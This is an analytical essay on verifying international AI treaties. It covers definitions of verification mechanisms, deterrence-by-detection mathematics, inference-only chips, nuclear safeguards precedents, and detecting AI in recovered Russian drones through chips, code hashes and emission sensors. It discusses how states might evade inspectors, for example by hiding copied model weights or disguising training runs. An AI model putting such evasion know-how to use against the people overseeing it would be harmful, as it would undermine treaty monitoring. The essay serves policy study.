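Mittelsteadt's definition of AI verification covers compliance with any treaty obligation that applies to AI, but his definition of mechanisms covers only illicit use and illicit control. Under his definitions, some of those obligations therefore have no verification mechanisms.

Suppose a treaty requires governments to declare every training run above a certain size a month before it starts. A company trains a translation model above that size, and its government doesn't declare the run. The treaty permits the run itself, and nobody has installed the model in a machine, so there is no illicit use and no illicit control. The government has still broken its obligation, and detecting this would be AI verification. But if a power meter revealed the run, the meter would not be an AI verification mechanism on a literal reading.

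Calling the data centre a "system" and the training run its "use of AI" would stretch Mittelsteadt's wording, even for a treaty that bans large runs, because his "systems" are machines such as drones. He separates chips used to train AI from those used to run it, and says the latter matter most for his purposes. Reading the wording this way also doesn't cover the duty to declare, which a government violates by staying silent.

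Many of the rules researchers now discuss fall into this gap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of artificial superintelligence. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. They treat verification as a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other, but most of what verifiers would look for is neither illicit use nor illicit control in Mittelsteadt's sense.

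Research is the clearest case of something a treaty might restrict even though no machine is using AI and no AI is controlling a machine. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a lasting halt to AI development would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, because progress in one could offset limits on the others. Three scientists at a whiteboard could breach such a halt by working out a more efficient way to train models.

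The gap exists because Mittelsteadt limited his definition of mechanisms, but not his definition of verification, to AI in machines. He confined his report to AI in machines because many proposals for AI arms control would require a human to make decisions about the use of force, or would ban AI from controlling certain systems. This was a reasonable limit for a short report.

In another respect, the definition of mechanisms is broader than the definition of AI verification, because it refers to "regulatory compliance" and does not mention countries or treaties. A national regulator checking drones under domestic law could therefore use AI verification mechanisms without carrying out AI verification.

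Adding illicit training as a third violation would still miss the undeclared run and the scientists at the whiteboard. It is simpler to define an AI verification mechanism as a tool or procedure that helps discourage or detect breaches of a treaty rule on AI, and to let the treaty determine what counts as a breach.

This wording covers both of Mittelsteadt's violations wherever a treaty forbids them, and it removes the promise to "ensure" compliance. Like his definition of AI verification, it leaves out checks under purely domestic law. However, it gives inspectors less guidance, because they have to read the treaty to learn what counts as a "breach", whereas "illicit control" directs them to the command to fire. The two original violations are therefore worth keeping as examples.

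### Confidence as a third aim

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists three functions of AI verification: detecting non-compliance, deterring deliberate violations, and building confidence by letting parties demonstrate their compliance. The same three functions appear in the title of Dahlman's 2010 article for UNIDIR. Mittelsteadt hoped his mechanisms would build trust in the rules, but his definition includes only discouraging and detecting non-compliance.

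Confidence matters most to a state that complies and wants others to know it. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, has co-written a proposal for pausing AI training. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, he points out that it is hard to make a deal if you can't prove to the other side that you are keeping it. The proposal assumes that the United States and China would each want to pause only if they could verify that the other had paused.

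The most convincing evidence may be secret. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that could let one state run an agreed program on its private data and show another state only the result. The other state could still confirm that the right program was run on the right data. In principle, the United States and China could use these techniques to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without exposing their secrets.

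The UN board describes a more concrete version, which uses a security feature of the most recent chips. A developer supplies an AI model and an evaluator supplies a set of test questions. Both can inspect the code that runs the test, but neither sees what the other supplied, and both learn only the final result. The board warns that this confidentiality probably wouldn't withstand every attack a state could mount, which matters a lot if the evaluator works for a rival government.

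Building confidence is arguably not a separate aim from detecting violations. A test gives other states good reason for confidence only if it would probably have found a violation had there been one. A guided tour of a data centre may make visitors feel confident, but it gives them little reason to be. Justified confidence therefore comes from detection, and a definition that mentions detection already covers it.

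There are still practical reasons to list demonstrating compliance as a separate aim. An inspecting state can count power lines on satellite photographs without the inspected state's help, but most ways of demonstrating compliance require that help. The inspected state may also be willing to pay for better instruments, because it benefits from convincing others. Demonstrating compliance can also conflict with deterrence. A government that keeps the quality of its satellites secret may make potential cheats more nervous, but it can't easily use those satellites to convince third countries that a treaty is working.

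The repaired definition doesn't need to mention confidence-building separately, as long as mechanisms that "detect" breaches include those that can credibly show there are none.

### Chips that block forbidden computations

The UN board adds that some verification technologies could also prevent violations. Mittelsteadt's definition doesn't mention prevention, but his report proposes software checkpoints that would stop an AI's command to fire from reaching a drone's weapons. A working checkpoint would prevent the violation and, more importantly for Mittelsteadt, show an inspector that the AI cannot control the weapons.

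Similar ideas exist for data centres. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years in the training of new frontier models. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train such models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed to train new ones. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, also a member of the group, told Nautilus that the chips could be limited to approved models that had passed safety standards. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint by members of the group, describes a version in which the model's weights are built permanently into the chip.

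Whether such a chip verifies compliance or enforces it depends partly on what "enforce" means. In arms control, enforcement is how other states respond to a breach, such as by imposing sanctions. A chip that blocks a training run prevents the breach, so there is nothing to enforce in that sense. Engineers use "enforce" to mean making a system follow a rule, and the UN board uses it this way when it writes that future hardware might attest to any property of a computation "or even" enforce it.

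Blocking training that violates a treaty is prevention, and it contributes to verification only when other states can learn something from it. A chip that blocked the training without reporting anything would prevent the violation but give other states no new information. A chip that allowed the training and notified an inspectorate, as in the "chip-based reporting" that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes, would detect the violation without preventing it. A chip that blocked the training and reported the attempt would do both.

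Inspectors can learn something even from a chip that reports nothing about its activity, if they can examine it. Suppose they take a random sample of chips from a data centre, confirm that none can practically train a frontier model, and satisfy themselves that the rest are the same. They can then conclude that nobody is training a frontier model there, without looking at any computations. The chip's design lets them check what hardware is in the data centre, which is easier than checking what the data centre is doing.

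This doesn't remove the need for other verification. Fithian says that governments would still have to find and register the vast majority of existing chips and check that their owners weren't using them for training until the chips were phased out. The tools for this are still being developed. He is reassured that a violation would have to be large to matter. He estimates that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. Mint explains that one computer training a small model might be impossible to find, but an evader who wanted to go well beyond Astra would have to take over hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and disguise the training as other work.

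There are good reasons to distinguish prevention from verification even when one chip does both. A faulty reporting chip might send a false alarm, which inspectors can investigate while the work continues, but a faulty blocking chip might shut down a hospital's diagnostic system. A government might also let a rival monitor its chips but refuse to let it disable them. If a blocking mechanism fails unnoticed, states may believe a violation is impossible while it is happening, so they would want an independent way to detect it.

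The same distinction applies to cloud companies under the UN board's notification scheme. Checking that a developer has notified the authorities is verification, and refusing the developer access to the chips is prevention. The board argues that computing power allows both because its owners can withhold it.

### Sorting mechanisms by how they work

Mechanisms can also be classified by approach rather than aim. In their November 2026 paper for the Safe AI Forum, Shih and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Judging by their names, the first relies on people examining records and premises, the second on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, and the third on chips and data centres. Shih and colleagues call the approaches complementary and note that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

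The UN board has four categories:

- human-led audits, which require some access and trust;
- software that creates records which are hard to falsify;
- hardware that attests to what developers have done;
- protections for whistleblowers, so that employees can say credibly whether their employers' claims are true.

The first three seem to correspond roughly to the Safe AI Forum's approaches. Whistleblowers fit less well, since they provide human evidence but don't need permission to inspect.

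Human auditors can examine aspects of an organisation that a chip cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they assess the whole organisation, including its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. It also proposes "AI Assurance Levels" to standardise what different audits can conclude, with the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally. These audits require enough competent auditors and credible oversight of their work. Rival governments may struggle to agree on auditors they both trust, which is partly why the UN board finds hardware attractive.

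Proof can replace some of this trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) points out that mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether code written by a model does what its developer claims. Dong also suggests keeping tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. But a proof about one program can't rule out that someone is running a different program in another building, so the completeness problem that nuclear inspectors faced in Iraq remains.

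Hardware has its own weaknesses. A tamper-detecting power meter can measure how much energy a chip uses, but the UN board notes that it can't verify what the chip is computing. More ambitious hardware might be able to, but experts disagree about whether it would work between rival states. Their estimates range from production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Even if the hardware worked, several countries would have to audit it for backdoors, so an infrastructure-based mechanism still needs human oversight.

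Sorting mechanisms by means is most useful to the engineers who build a verification system, because it helps them decide what to develop and makes shared weaknesses easier to spot. Suppose a treaty relies on a power meter, a network monitor and an activity log on each chip to detect violations. If one company supplies all the hardware, these are not independent safeguards, because a single hidden flaw could defeat them all. Replacing one of them with an audit or a whistleblower programme might add more protection than improving all three.

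*Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups its ten methods by whose permission they need, which is often what matters to negotiators. Five need little or no access from the suspected state: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. A government could start using these before any treaty existed. The state has to allow the next three, which are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, depend on agreed rules for advanced hardware.

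None of these arrangements shows whether a mechanism is any good, because both audits and chips can work well or be useless. A mechanism's quality depends more on its aim. A detection tool is good if it finds violations without accusing too many innocent states. Judging a deterrent requires looking at how potential violators behave, and a tool for building confidence has to give a sceptical rival good reason to believe that the other side is complying. The same inspection might serve one aim but not another. For example, a visit announced a month in advance might reassure an ally while giving a cheat plenty of time to remove the AI from its drones.

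## Deterring violations through the risk of discovery

A verification mechanism can deter a violation without inspectors ever learning that anyone considered it. Suppose a treaty says that only a human may fire an armed drone, and an air force considers letting the targeting AI do it instead. Its engineers could make the change in an afternoon. But the drones carry sensors that might detect the new software, and because nobody in the air force knows how good the sensors are, the commander decides not to risk it.

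Mittelsteadt's definition includes discouraging violations, which depends on a potential evader lacking "certainty about the likelihood of discovery". The phrase comes from General John Shalikashvili, who reviewed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for the US president. Dahlman's article for UNIDIR quotes his view that verification is useful well beyond the range where monitors are confident of detecting a violation, because an evader in the "gray area" outside that range can't be sure of escaping. An evader who doesn't know the size below which monitoring stations miss every explosion can't safely test just below it, and has to test much smaller devices, take a chance or give up.

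### The precedent in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked with this idea since the early 1970s. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972) is the model for the agreements under which states without nuclear weapons open their civilian nuclear industry to inspection. It says that safeguards should detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes, and deter such diversion "by the risk of early detection". The paragraph that sets out these aims does not mention punishment.

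In a booklet for non-specialists, the IAEA (1983) explained that safeguards must be effective and that governments must also believe they are. The risk of discovery should be high enough that even a state determined to acquire nuclear weapons would choose another route over diverting material under inspection. It could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice, for example, but this would alarm other governments and might bring economic or military consequences. Such deterrence may not change what a government wants, but it can force the government to act openly. An AI treaty with a withdrawal clause could work similarly if a government had to give notice before starting any training that would exceed a cap.

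An article in the IAEA's bulletin reported the criticism that emphasizing deterrence diminished the importance of the basic undertaking in these agreements, a state's promise to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that many member states were by then putting more emphasis on assurance that nobody was diverting material. Few governments like being treated as suspects, even though the inspections may look much the same either way.

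### How high the risk has to be

A simple calculation gives the probability of detection needed to deter cheating. Suppose complying is worth 0 to a government. If it cheats undetected, it gains G. If inspectors detect the cheating, which happens with probability p, it gains nothing and loses L, for example through sanctions or a rival's rearmament.

Cheating therefore pays G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so on average it pays

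(1 − p)G − pL.

Cheating is worse than complying when this is less than 0, which means that pL must be greater than (1 − p)G. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

p > G/(G + L).

If G is 4 and L is 6, the threshold is 4/10, or 0.4. At a detection probability of 0.3, the expected value of cheating is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1, so the government cheats. At 0.5, it is 2 − 3 = −1, so the government complies. Inspectors who would miss 55 violations out of 100 can still deter this government, because their detection probability of 0.45 is above the threshold.

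Only the ratio of gain to loss matters. A government that thought the gain was ten times the loss would cheat unless the detection probability exceeded 10/11, or about 0.91. Nobody can measure the gain or the loss for a real government, so the formula is more useful for showing what raises or lowers the threshold than for setting an inspection budget.

Making cheating more expensive is one way to lower the threshold. Mittelsteadt wants his mechanisms to raise the cost of "spoofing", his word for deceiving inspectors. If hiding the violation costs 2, whether or not the deception works, the threshold in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

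Fear of a rival raises the threshold, the detection probability needed to deter a violation. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that weak monitoring gives states a reason to cheat before others do, as well as a better chance of getting away with it. A government that expects its rival to train a forbidden model in secret expects to fall behind if it complies. If that changes its payoff from complying from 0 to −2, the threshold rises to 0.6. Poor monitoring can therefore both lower the detection probability and raise the threshold.

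### Gains that survive discovery

So far, discovery has wiped out the whole gain. Often it doesn't. If a caught violator keeps a share s of the gain, where s runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), getting caught pays sG − L. The condition becomes

p > G/(G(1 − s) + L).

With G still at 4, the thresholds are:

| Share of the gain kept (s) | Threshold if L = 6 | Threshold if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
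| 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 | None |

The formula gives 4/3 in the last cell, but a probability cannot exceed 1. A government that keeps a gain of 4 and incurs a penalty of 3 has a net gain of 1 even if inspectors catch it every time. Inspections can deter cheating only if the penalty, L, is larger than the part of the gain that the violator keeps, sG.

A violator's ability to keep its advantage after being discovered is a serious problem for rules on training AI. If a state has three missiles too many, it can destroy them in front of inspectors, which removes most of the advantage. A developer that has trained a forbidden model can copy the weights and hide the copies before inspectors arrive. Even if it then deletes the original and hands over its chips, inspectors would struggle to establish that no copy survives, so the developer could keep nearly all of its advantage.

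An illicit model might be worth less in practice because the government that trained it has to keep it secret. The government couldn't sell access to it, and serving a large model to many users takes a lot of chips, which other states could look for. On the other hand, a treaty that stopped everyone else from training better models would keep the illicit one ahead for longer, and models normally lose value as better ones appear. A state that wanted the model only for a small weapons laboratory might also lose very little by hiding it.

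Deterrence therefore depends heavily on when inspectors discover a violation, as well as on how likely they are to discover it. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train. If inspectors discover a similar run in its first month, the developer has only a partly trained model to copy. If that model is worth a tenth of the full gain and the penalty is 3, the threshold is about 0.61, which good inspectors might reach. If they discover the run the day after it finishes, the developer may keep nearly all of the gain, and a penalty of 3 can't deter it.

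The IAEA based its detection times on how long a state would need to turn material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimated this would take seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metallic form, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and about a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Detecting the diversion of material within roughly that time gives other states a chance to act before the violator has those parts. For a training run, the comparable period is the time between starting the run and having a model worth keeping. A treaty could give inspectors more time by requiring inspections before training begins, while the developer is still assembling chips.

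A larger penalty also helps. With L at 6, even a developer that kept everything would face a threshold of 0.67. But the penalty would have to exceed the model's full value to the government that trained it, and a government that expected a decisive military advantage might not fear any penalty that others could credibly threaten.

### Why inspectors choose sites at random

The detection probability also depends on what the violator can predict. Suppose a country has ten data centres, inspectors can visit four each month, and a visit always reveals a forbidden training run. If the inspectors publish their schedule, a developer can train at one of the six unscheduled sites with no risk of detection that month. If they choose the four sites at random, the risk at every site is 0.4. That only equals the threshold in the first example, so the inspectors need a fifth monthly visit, which raises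 the risk to 0.5.

The chance of discovery rises with each draw. A run lasting five months would face five separate draws, and with four visits a month it would escape them all only about 8 per cent of the time. But some discoveries would come late, when the developer already had most of what it wanted.

Mathematicians study such contests as inspection games. The inspector would rather save the cost of a visit if the state is going to comply, and the state would rather cheat if no visit is coming. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side would always gain by switching, so in the usual solution both sides act partly at random. The inspector visits at the threshold rate given earlier, G/(G + L), where the state expects to do equally well by cheating or complying. The inspector does better if it can publicly commit to a slightly higher rate, because the state then has a reason to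 comply every time.

INFCIRC/153 makes modest use of unpredictable inspections. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and at least a week elsewhere. It may also carry out a portion of its routine inspections unannounced, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". It must take account of the plant's operating schedule and, where practicable, tell the state the general periods in which to expect inspections, so the operator can plan its work without knowing the day of an unannounced inspection.

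Selecting sites for inspection at random requires a list of sites. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers an AI version of the inventories that nuclear plants submit, in which companies would report the chips and other hardware in each data centre to a central authority. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no authority exists that could demand the reports. Random selection from declared sites would also miss any site that the state has left off the list.

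### What the violator believes

A government decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. If the true probability of detection is 0.3 but the government thinks it is 0.5, it complies. If the true probability is 0.6 but the government thinks it is 0.3, it cheats, and inspectors will probably catch it.

Mittelsteadt's point about uncertainty holds only if doubt raises a government's estimate of the risk far enough to deter it. If a government thought p was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 and went by the average, it would act as though p were 0.3. If its threshold for complying were 0.4, it would cheat despite its doubts, though a more cautious government might comply.

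The IAEA acknowledged that it could vary the intensity of its inspections but couldn't know what risk a particular state perceived. Bluffing about the strength of monitoring might therefore work for a while, but relying on it would be unwise. Baker assumes that states will usually recognise a weak monitoring system as weak, because experts scrutinise any system this important. For treaty designers, that seems safer than hoping nobody will notice. It also suggests that inspectors benefit from demonstrating good equipment, for example by letting sceptical engineers try to fool it.

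### Detection without a response

The best-known objection to relying on the risk of detection is that discovery may have no consequences. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised it in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". A year earlier, his RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) had stated that the risk of detection may not deter a violator who doesn't fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. The 1961 article added that a state might expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the other side's reaction.

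Suppose a government is deterred only if the chance of detection exceeds 0.4 when other states respond to every violation that inspectors find. If those states respond to only half of the detected violations, and the violator keeps its whole gain when they don't respond, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response must exceed 0.4. Inspectors then need a detection probability above 0.8. If states respond less than 40 per cent of the time, even perfect inspectors can't deter this government.

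Deterrence also depends on the kind of response. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé distinguished military measures that only restore the balance from measures that punish. Under a restorative response, the injured state goes back to building the weapons it would have built without the treaty. The violator loses its advantage but nothing more, and Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". L is therefore 0 and the threshold is G/G, or 1, so cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain.

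A punitive response would leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, perhaps because its rival rearms beyond the old level. Iklé thought this a better deterrent, but the states that carry it out must make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and accepting a greater risk of an arms race, so a violator may doubt that they will go through with it. Iklé had little faith in world opinion as a substitute, because people forget.

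Later experience supports much of his pessimism. The IAEA's 1983 booklet judged collective sanctions against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 not very effective, and noted that states are very reluctant to specify in advance how they would punish a breach. Roberts adds that cheating may threaten only a few of a treaty's members, leaving the rest little reason to help respond, and that this problem grew as treaties gained members. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's. Governments may also doubt the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to convince many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

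Robert Gallucci, the US negotiator with North Korea in the 1990s, credited sanctions with helping to bring its leaders to the decisions Washington wanted. The IAEA expected the reactions of individual states to matter more than formal penalties, and thought that a violator would face at least some public humiliation. The loss from being caught, L, is therefore unlikely to be zero, although a violator can't know it in advance any more than it can know p, the probability of being caught.

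Iklé's objection shows that verification alone can't deter, but verification still matters because states can hardly punish a violation they know nothing about. States should therefore agree on the response before anyone cheats. Under an AI treaty, the parties could agree to cut off supplies of advanced chips to any state that carried out a forbidden training run. This would add to the penalty and might also reduce how much of the gain the violator kept, because a lead gained in training is worth less without enough chips to run the model. The threat would be weak against a state that made its own advanced chips.

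### Misjudgements and accidents

Leaders may also miscalculate, or hardly calculate at all. A president who trusts his engineers to hide anything will underestimate p, and one who expects to lose a war without the weapon may not care about L. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, but the adventurous ones may be more dangerous.

The formula can't fix this, but it suggests leaving a margin. If the threshold is 0.4, inspections with a detection probability of 0.9 will deter even a leader who believes the probability is half that. The IAEA aimed for 90 to 95 per cent when sampling nuclear material, although it had no way of calculating an overall figure for a plant where it also relied on cameras and seals. If a leader underestimates good inspectors and violates the treaty, the inspectors will still probably catch the violation.

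The risk of discovery cannot directly deter accidental breaches, because nobody decides to commit them. If a contractor installs the wrong software on a drone and gives its AI access to the weapons, a higher penalty would not have made him check the software first. But the risk can indirectly reduce such breaches by giving governments a reason to train contractors, check updates and correct mistakes before inspectors find them.

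False alarms make deterrence harder because complying no longer guarantees that a state will avoid punishment. Suppose a compliant state has a 5 per cent chance of suffering the full penalty of 6 because of a false alarm. The payoff from complying is then −0.3 instead of 0, and the deterrence threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.43. If the chance were 50 per cent, the threshold would be 0.7. Inspectors can avoid most of this problem by investigating anomalies before they accuse a state. The IAEA's booklet reports that the agency's checks found numerous anomalies every year, usually caused by printing errors, problems of interpretation, measurement errors or faulty instruments, and that investigators had resolved every one.

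### Evidence that deterrence works

It is hard to tell whether deterrence works, because a state with no detected violations may have feared discovery, never wanted to cheat, or cheated without getting caught. By 1983 the IAEA had applied safeguards for about twenty years without concluding that any state had diverted nuclear material. In a booklet, the IAEA conceded that deterrence was probably relevant "in very few cases, if any", since states accept safeguards voluntarily. Patrick Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, found little evidence that the agency had prevented diversion in a timely manner.

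A clean record is weak evidence. The 1983 booklet described Iraq as abiding by its safeguards obligations. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq had been violating them, and Baker writes that the country nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

Researchers can learn more by testing the parts of the deterrence condition separately. They can estimate p, the probability of detection, without waiting for a real violation, for instance by hiding AI software in some test drones and counting how many inspectors identify. The IAEA similarly treated its many harmless anomalies as a sign that its system was detecting discrepancies. L, the violator's loss if caught, is harder to test, but past responses to violations give some indication. Neither method shows what a government privately believes about p or L.

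In his review of nuclear verification, Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems, which had detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations. Older safeguards, which concentrated on declared plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. This pattern fits the view that governments avoided cheating where they expected inspectors and cheated elsewhere. It doesn't prove that view, because a government might have built a secret plant for other reasons, such as hiding the project from its own officials.

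## Detecting the illicit use of AI

Inspectors look for different things depending on where the AI runs. They check whether a machine such as a drone contains AI in violation of a treaty. A data centre full of AI chips obviously contains AI, so there they check whether its operators are using the computing power for a forbidden purpose, such as a training run above a treaty's cap.

### Looking for AI chips in a machine

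The treaty in the earlier example bans all AI from small surveillance drones. Few air forces would let inspectors read every line of a drone's software. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors look at the chips instead. They would open the casing and check for the kinds of chip that AI software runs best on. Inspectors would learn much less about a drone's design from its circuit boards than from its code, so a government might let them check the whole drone this way.

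Specialised chips help because a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in any computer, does most of these calculations one after another. An AI chip does many at once, rounds the numbers more coarsely to save time and has memory close by. Graphics processing units (GPUs) work this way, as do many application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which engineers design for one kind of task.

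The method's main limit is that a CPU can run the same neural network more slowly, so an inspector who finds no AI chip can't conclude that the drone has no AI. Mittelsteadt accepted this for small drones but thought it mattered less for large ones, which have to react fast. He added that regulators might not worry much about an autonomous weapon too slow to be a real threat.

Finding an AI-capable chip also doesn't prove that a machine uses AI. A GPU in a surveillance drone might only compress video. If a treaty allows AI for navigation but not for recognising people, one chip could run both programs, and inspecting it won't show which are installed. Chip inspection is therefore best suited to a complete ban. Even then, Mittelsteadt recommends it only as a "first pass" to decide which machines need a closer look.

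### The five-year forecast and the drones of 2025 and 2026

In February 2021, Mittelsteadt predicted that within five years inspectors would be able to clearly identify most machines with built-in AI by their chips. He based this on a 2019 article by the consultancy McKinsey, which he cited as estimating that ASICs would make up 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems. That period ended in February 2026. The war in Ukraine offers a way to check the forecast, because Ukrainian investigators take apart recovered Russian drones and publish their findings.

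Several of these drones fit the forecast. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported that the V2U strike drone, which can search for and select its own targets, carries a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin. The Jetson Orin is a small computing module for robots and cameras, with a GPU for running AI. The same month, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025) described a version of the long-range Shahed that has an American computer and can recognise and strike predefined targets.

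In 2026, examiners also recovered Jetson modules from drones that Russia had tested around Zaporizhzhia between May and July, according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian investigators believe these drones could make the final decision to strike without an operator. One of them killed three people on 6 July, apparently while heading for a petrol station.

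The chip was only part of the evidence in that case. According to *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*, published by the Moldovan news site Deschide.md, one recovered module was unencrypted, so analysts could read its software and stored images. These showed that the Russians had trained the system to recognise certain types of target, including petrol stations. Ukraine's defence intelligence agency had less evidence when it found a Jetson in a new Russian missile, the S-71M, and said only that the missile may have used it for AI guidance.

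An inspector could learn very little from the hardware on some other drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals details of Russian drone carrying Verba anti-aircraft missiles* (January 2026) lists a tracker based on a Raspberry microcomputer among the standard parts of a Geran, the Russian name for the Shahed. heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4* reports a similar find in a jet-powered model. The Raspberry Pi is a cheap general-purpose computer popular with hobbyists. Neither report mentions AI, and an inspector couldn't tell by looking at the board whether it ran a neural network or simpler tracking software.

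Cheap hardware also weakens Mittelsteadt's argument that regulators need only worry about powerful machines. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Ukrainian developers build small AI models to run on small, inexpensive chips with limited computing power. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) describes a vision module that costs about $70 and keeps a drone locked on to its target when the radio link fails. In preliminary data from one brigade, the module raised the hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent. That result may not hold elsewhere, but a $70 part with a similar effect would be militarily significant.

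It isn't always clear what counts as AI. Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone can strike autonomously once an operator has chosen the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Software that follows a target in a video might use a trained neural network or fixed rules that a programmer wrote decades ago. A treaty that bans "AI" would have to specify whether it covers both.

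Experts can also draw different conclusions from the same model of drone. Bondar (2026), also writing for CSIS, considers the V2U likely to be fully autonomous, partly because intercepted drones had enough onboard computing power and lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But the Ukrainian outlet Espreso reports that the V2U has a mobile-network modem through which an operator can fly it. Russia may have built the V2U in more than one configuration, so inspectors should be careful about generalizing from one drone to the others.

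The forecast looks partly right. Inspectors could have identified some of the most capable Russian drones by their chips, although the Jetson is a versatile module with a GPU rather than the single-purpose ASIC that McKinsey had in mind. The finds can't show whether inspectors could identify *most* drones with AI this way. The wrecks aren't a random sample, and foreign AI chips are more newsworthy than ordinary processors, so drones that run AI on ordinary processors would be missing from the record.

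### Checking that the code is still the same

A drone's owner could load different software soon after an inspection, so Mittelsteadt proposes ways to check later that the code hasn't changed. One is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. In Mittelsteadt's example, the nearly 40,000 words of the Book of Genesis become a hash of 64 characters.

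After approving a drone, an inspector would hash its code and keep the result. On the next visit, the inspector would hash the code again and compare the two hashes. If they match, the code is almost certainly the same, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different programs produce the same hash when using the best current hash functions. The inspector can keep the hash without learning how the drone works, because nobody can work backwards from it to the code. Researchers have found flaws in some older hash functions, so a treaty would need a procedure for replacing one that failed.

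A hash only shows whether the code matches the version that inspectors approved. If they missed a forbidden program on their first visit, the hashes will keep matching as long as it stays there. If the hashes differ, inspectors can't tell from them what changed, because fixing a typo in an error message alters the hash as much as adding a face-recognition program. Inspectors also need to trust the equipment that computes the hash and know that it read all of the drone's software.

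Lawful updates cause the most practical trouble. If an air force fixes a navigation fault in 1,000 drones, all 1,000 hashes change on the same day. The air force could avoid false alarms by submitting the update to inspectors in advance. They would examine it once, register its hash, and ask the air force to explain any drone with a different hash.

That might work for an aircraft that gets new software twice a year. It would be very hard to apply to the Ukrainian models that CSIS describes, which developers can quickly retrain as conditions at the front change. Mittelsteadt suggests hashing only the parts of the code that matter to the treaty, so that updates elsewhere wouldn't raise an alarm. But under a complete ban on AI, every part matters, because the AI could be in any of them.

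Mittelsteadt also considers code obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but people can't understand it. Inspectors could keep a copy of the scrambled program and compare it with the one they find on their next visit. He regards this as less secure than hashing. The US defence research agency DARPA had estimated that breaking the best techniques then available took about a day's work, and it was funding research into stronger ones. Even a well-scrambled program may reveal what a machine can do.

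### Monitoring electromagnetic emissions

The emission sensor that Mittelsteadt proposes for drones could detect changes between inspectors' visits. The current a processor draws varies slightly with each instruction, and the varying current gives off radio waves that the sensor's antenna can pick up from nearby. He cites research in which such a system detected malicious software "more than 99 percent of the time", and concludes that inspectors could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt".

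*IDEA* (Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, also called IDEA, for protecting devices such as medical pumps and factory controllers from hackers. Most of the researchers were at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and DARPA partly funded the work. The system first records the emissions of a device known to be clean. It then cuts the signal into overlapping fragments, each about five microseconds long on the main test board, and stores them in a "dictionary" of normal behaviour.

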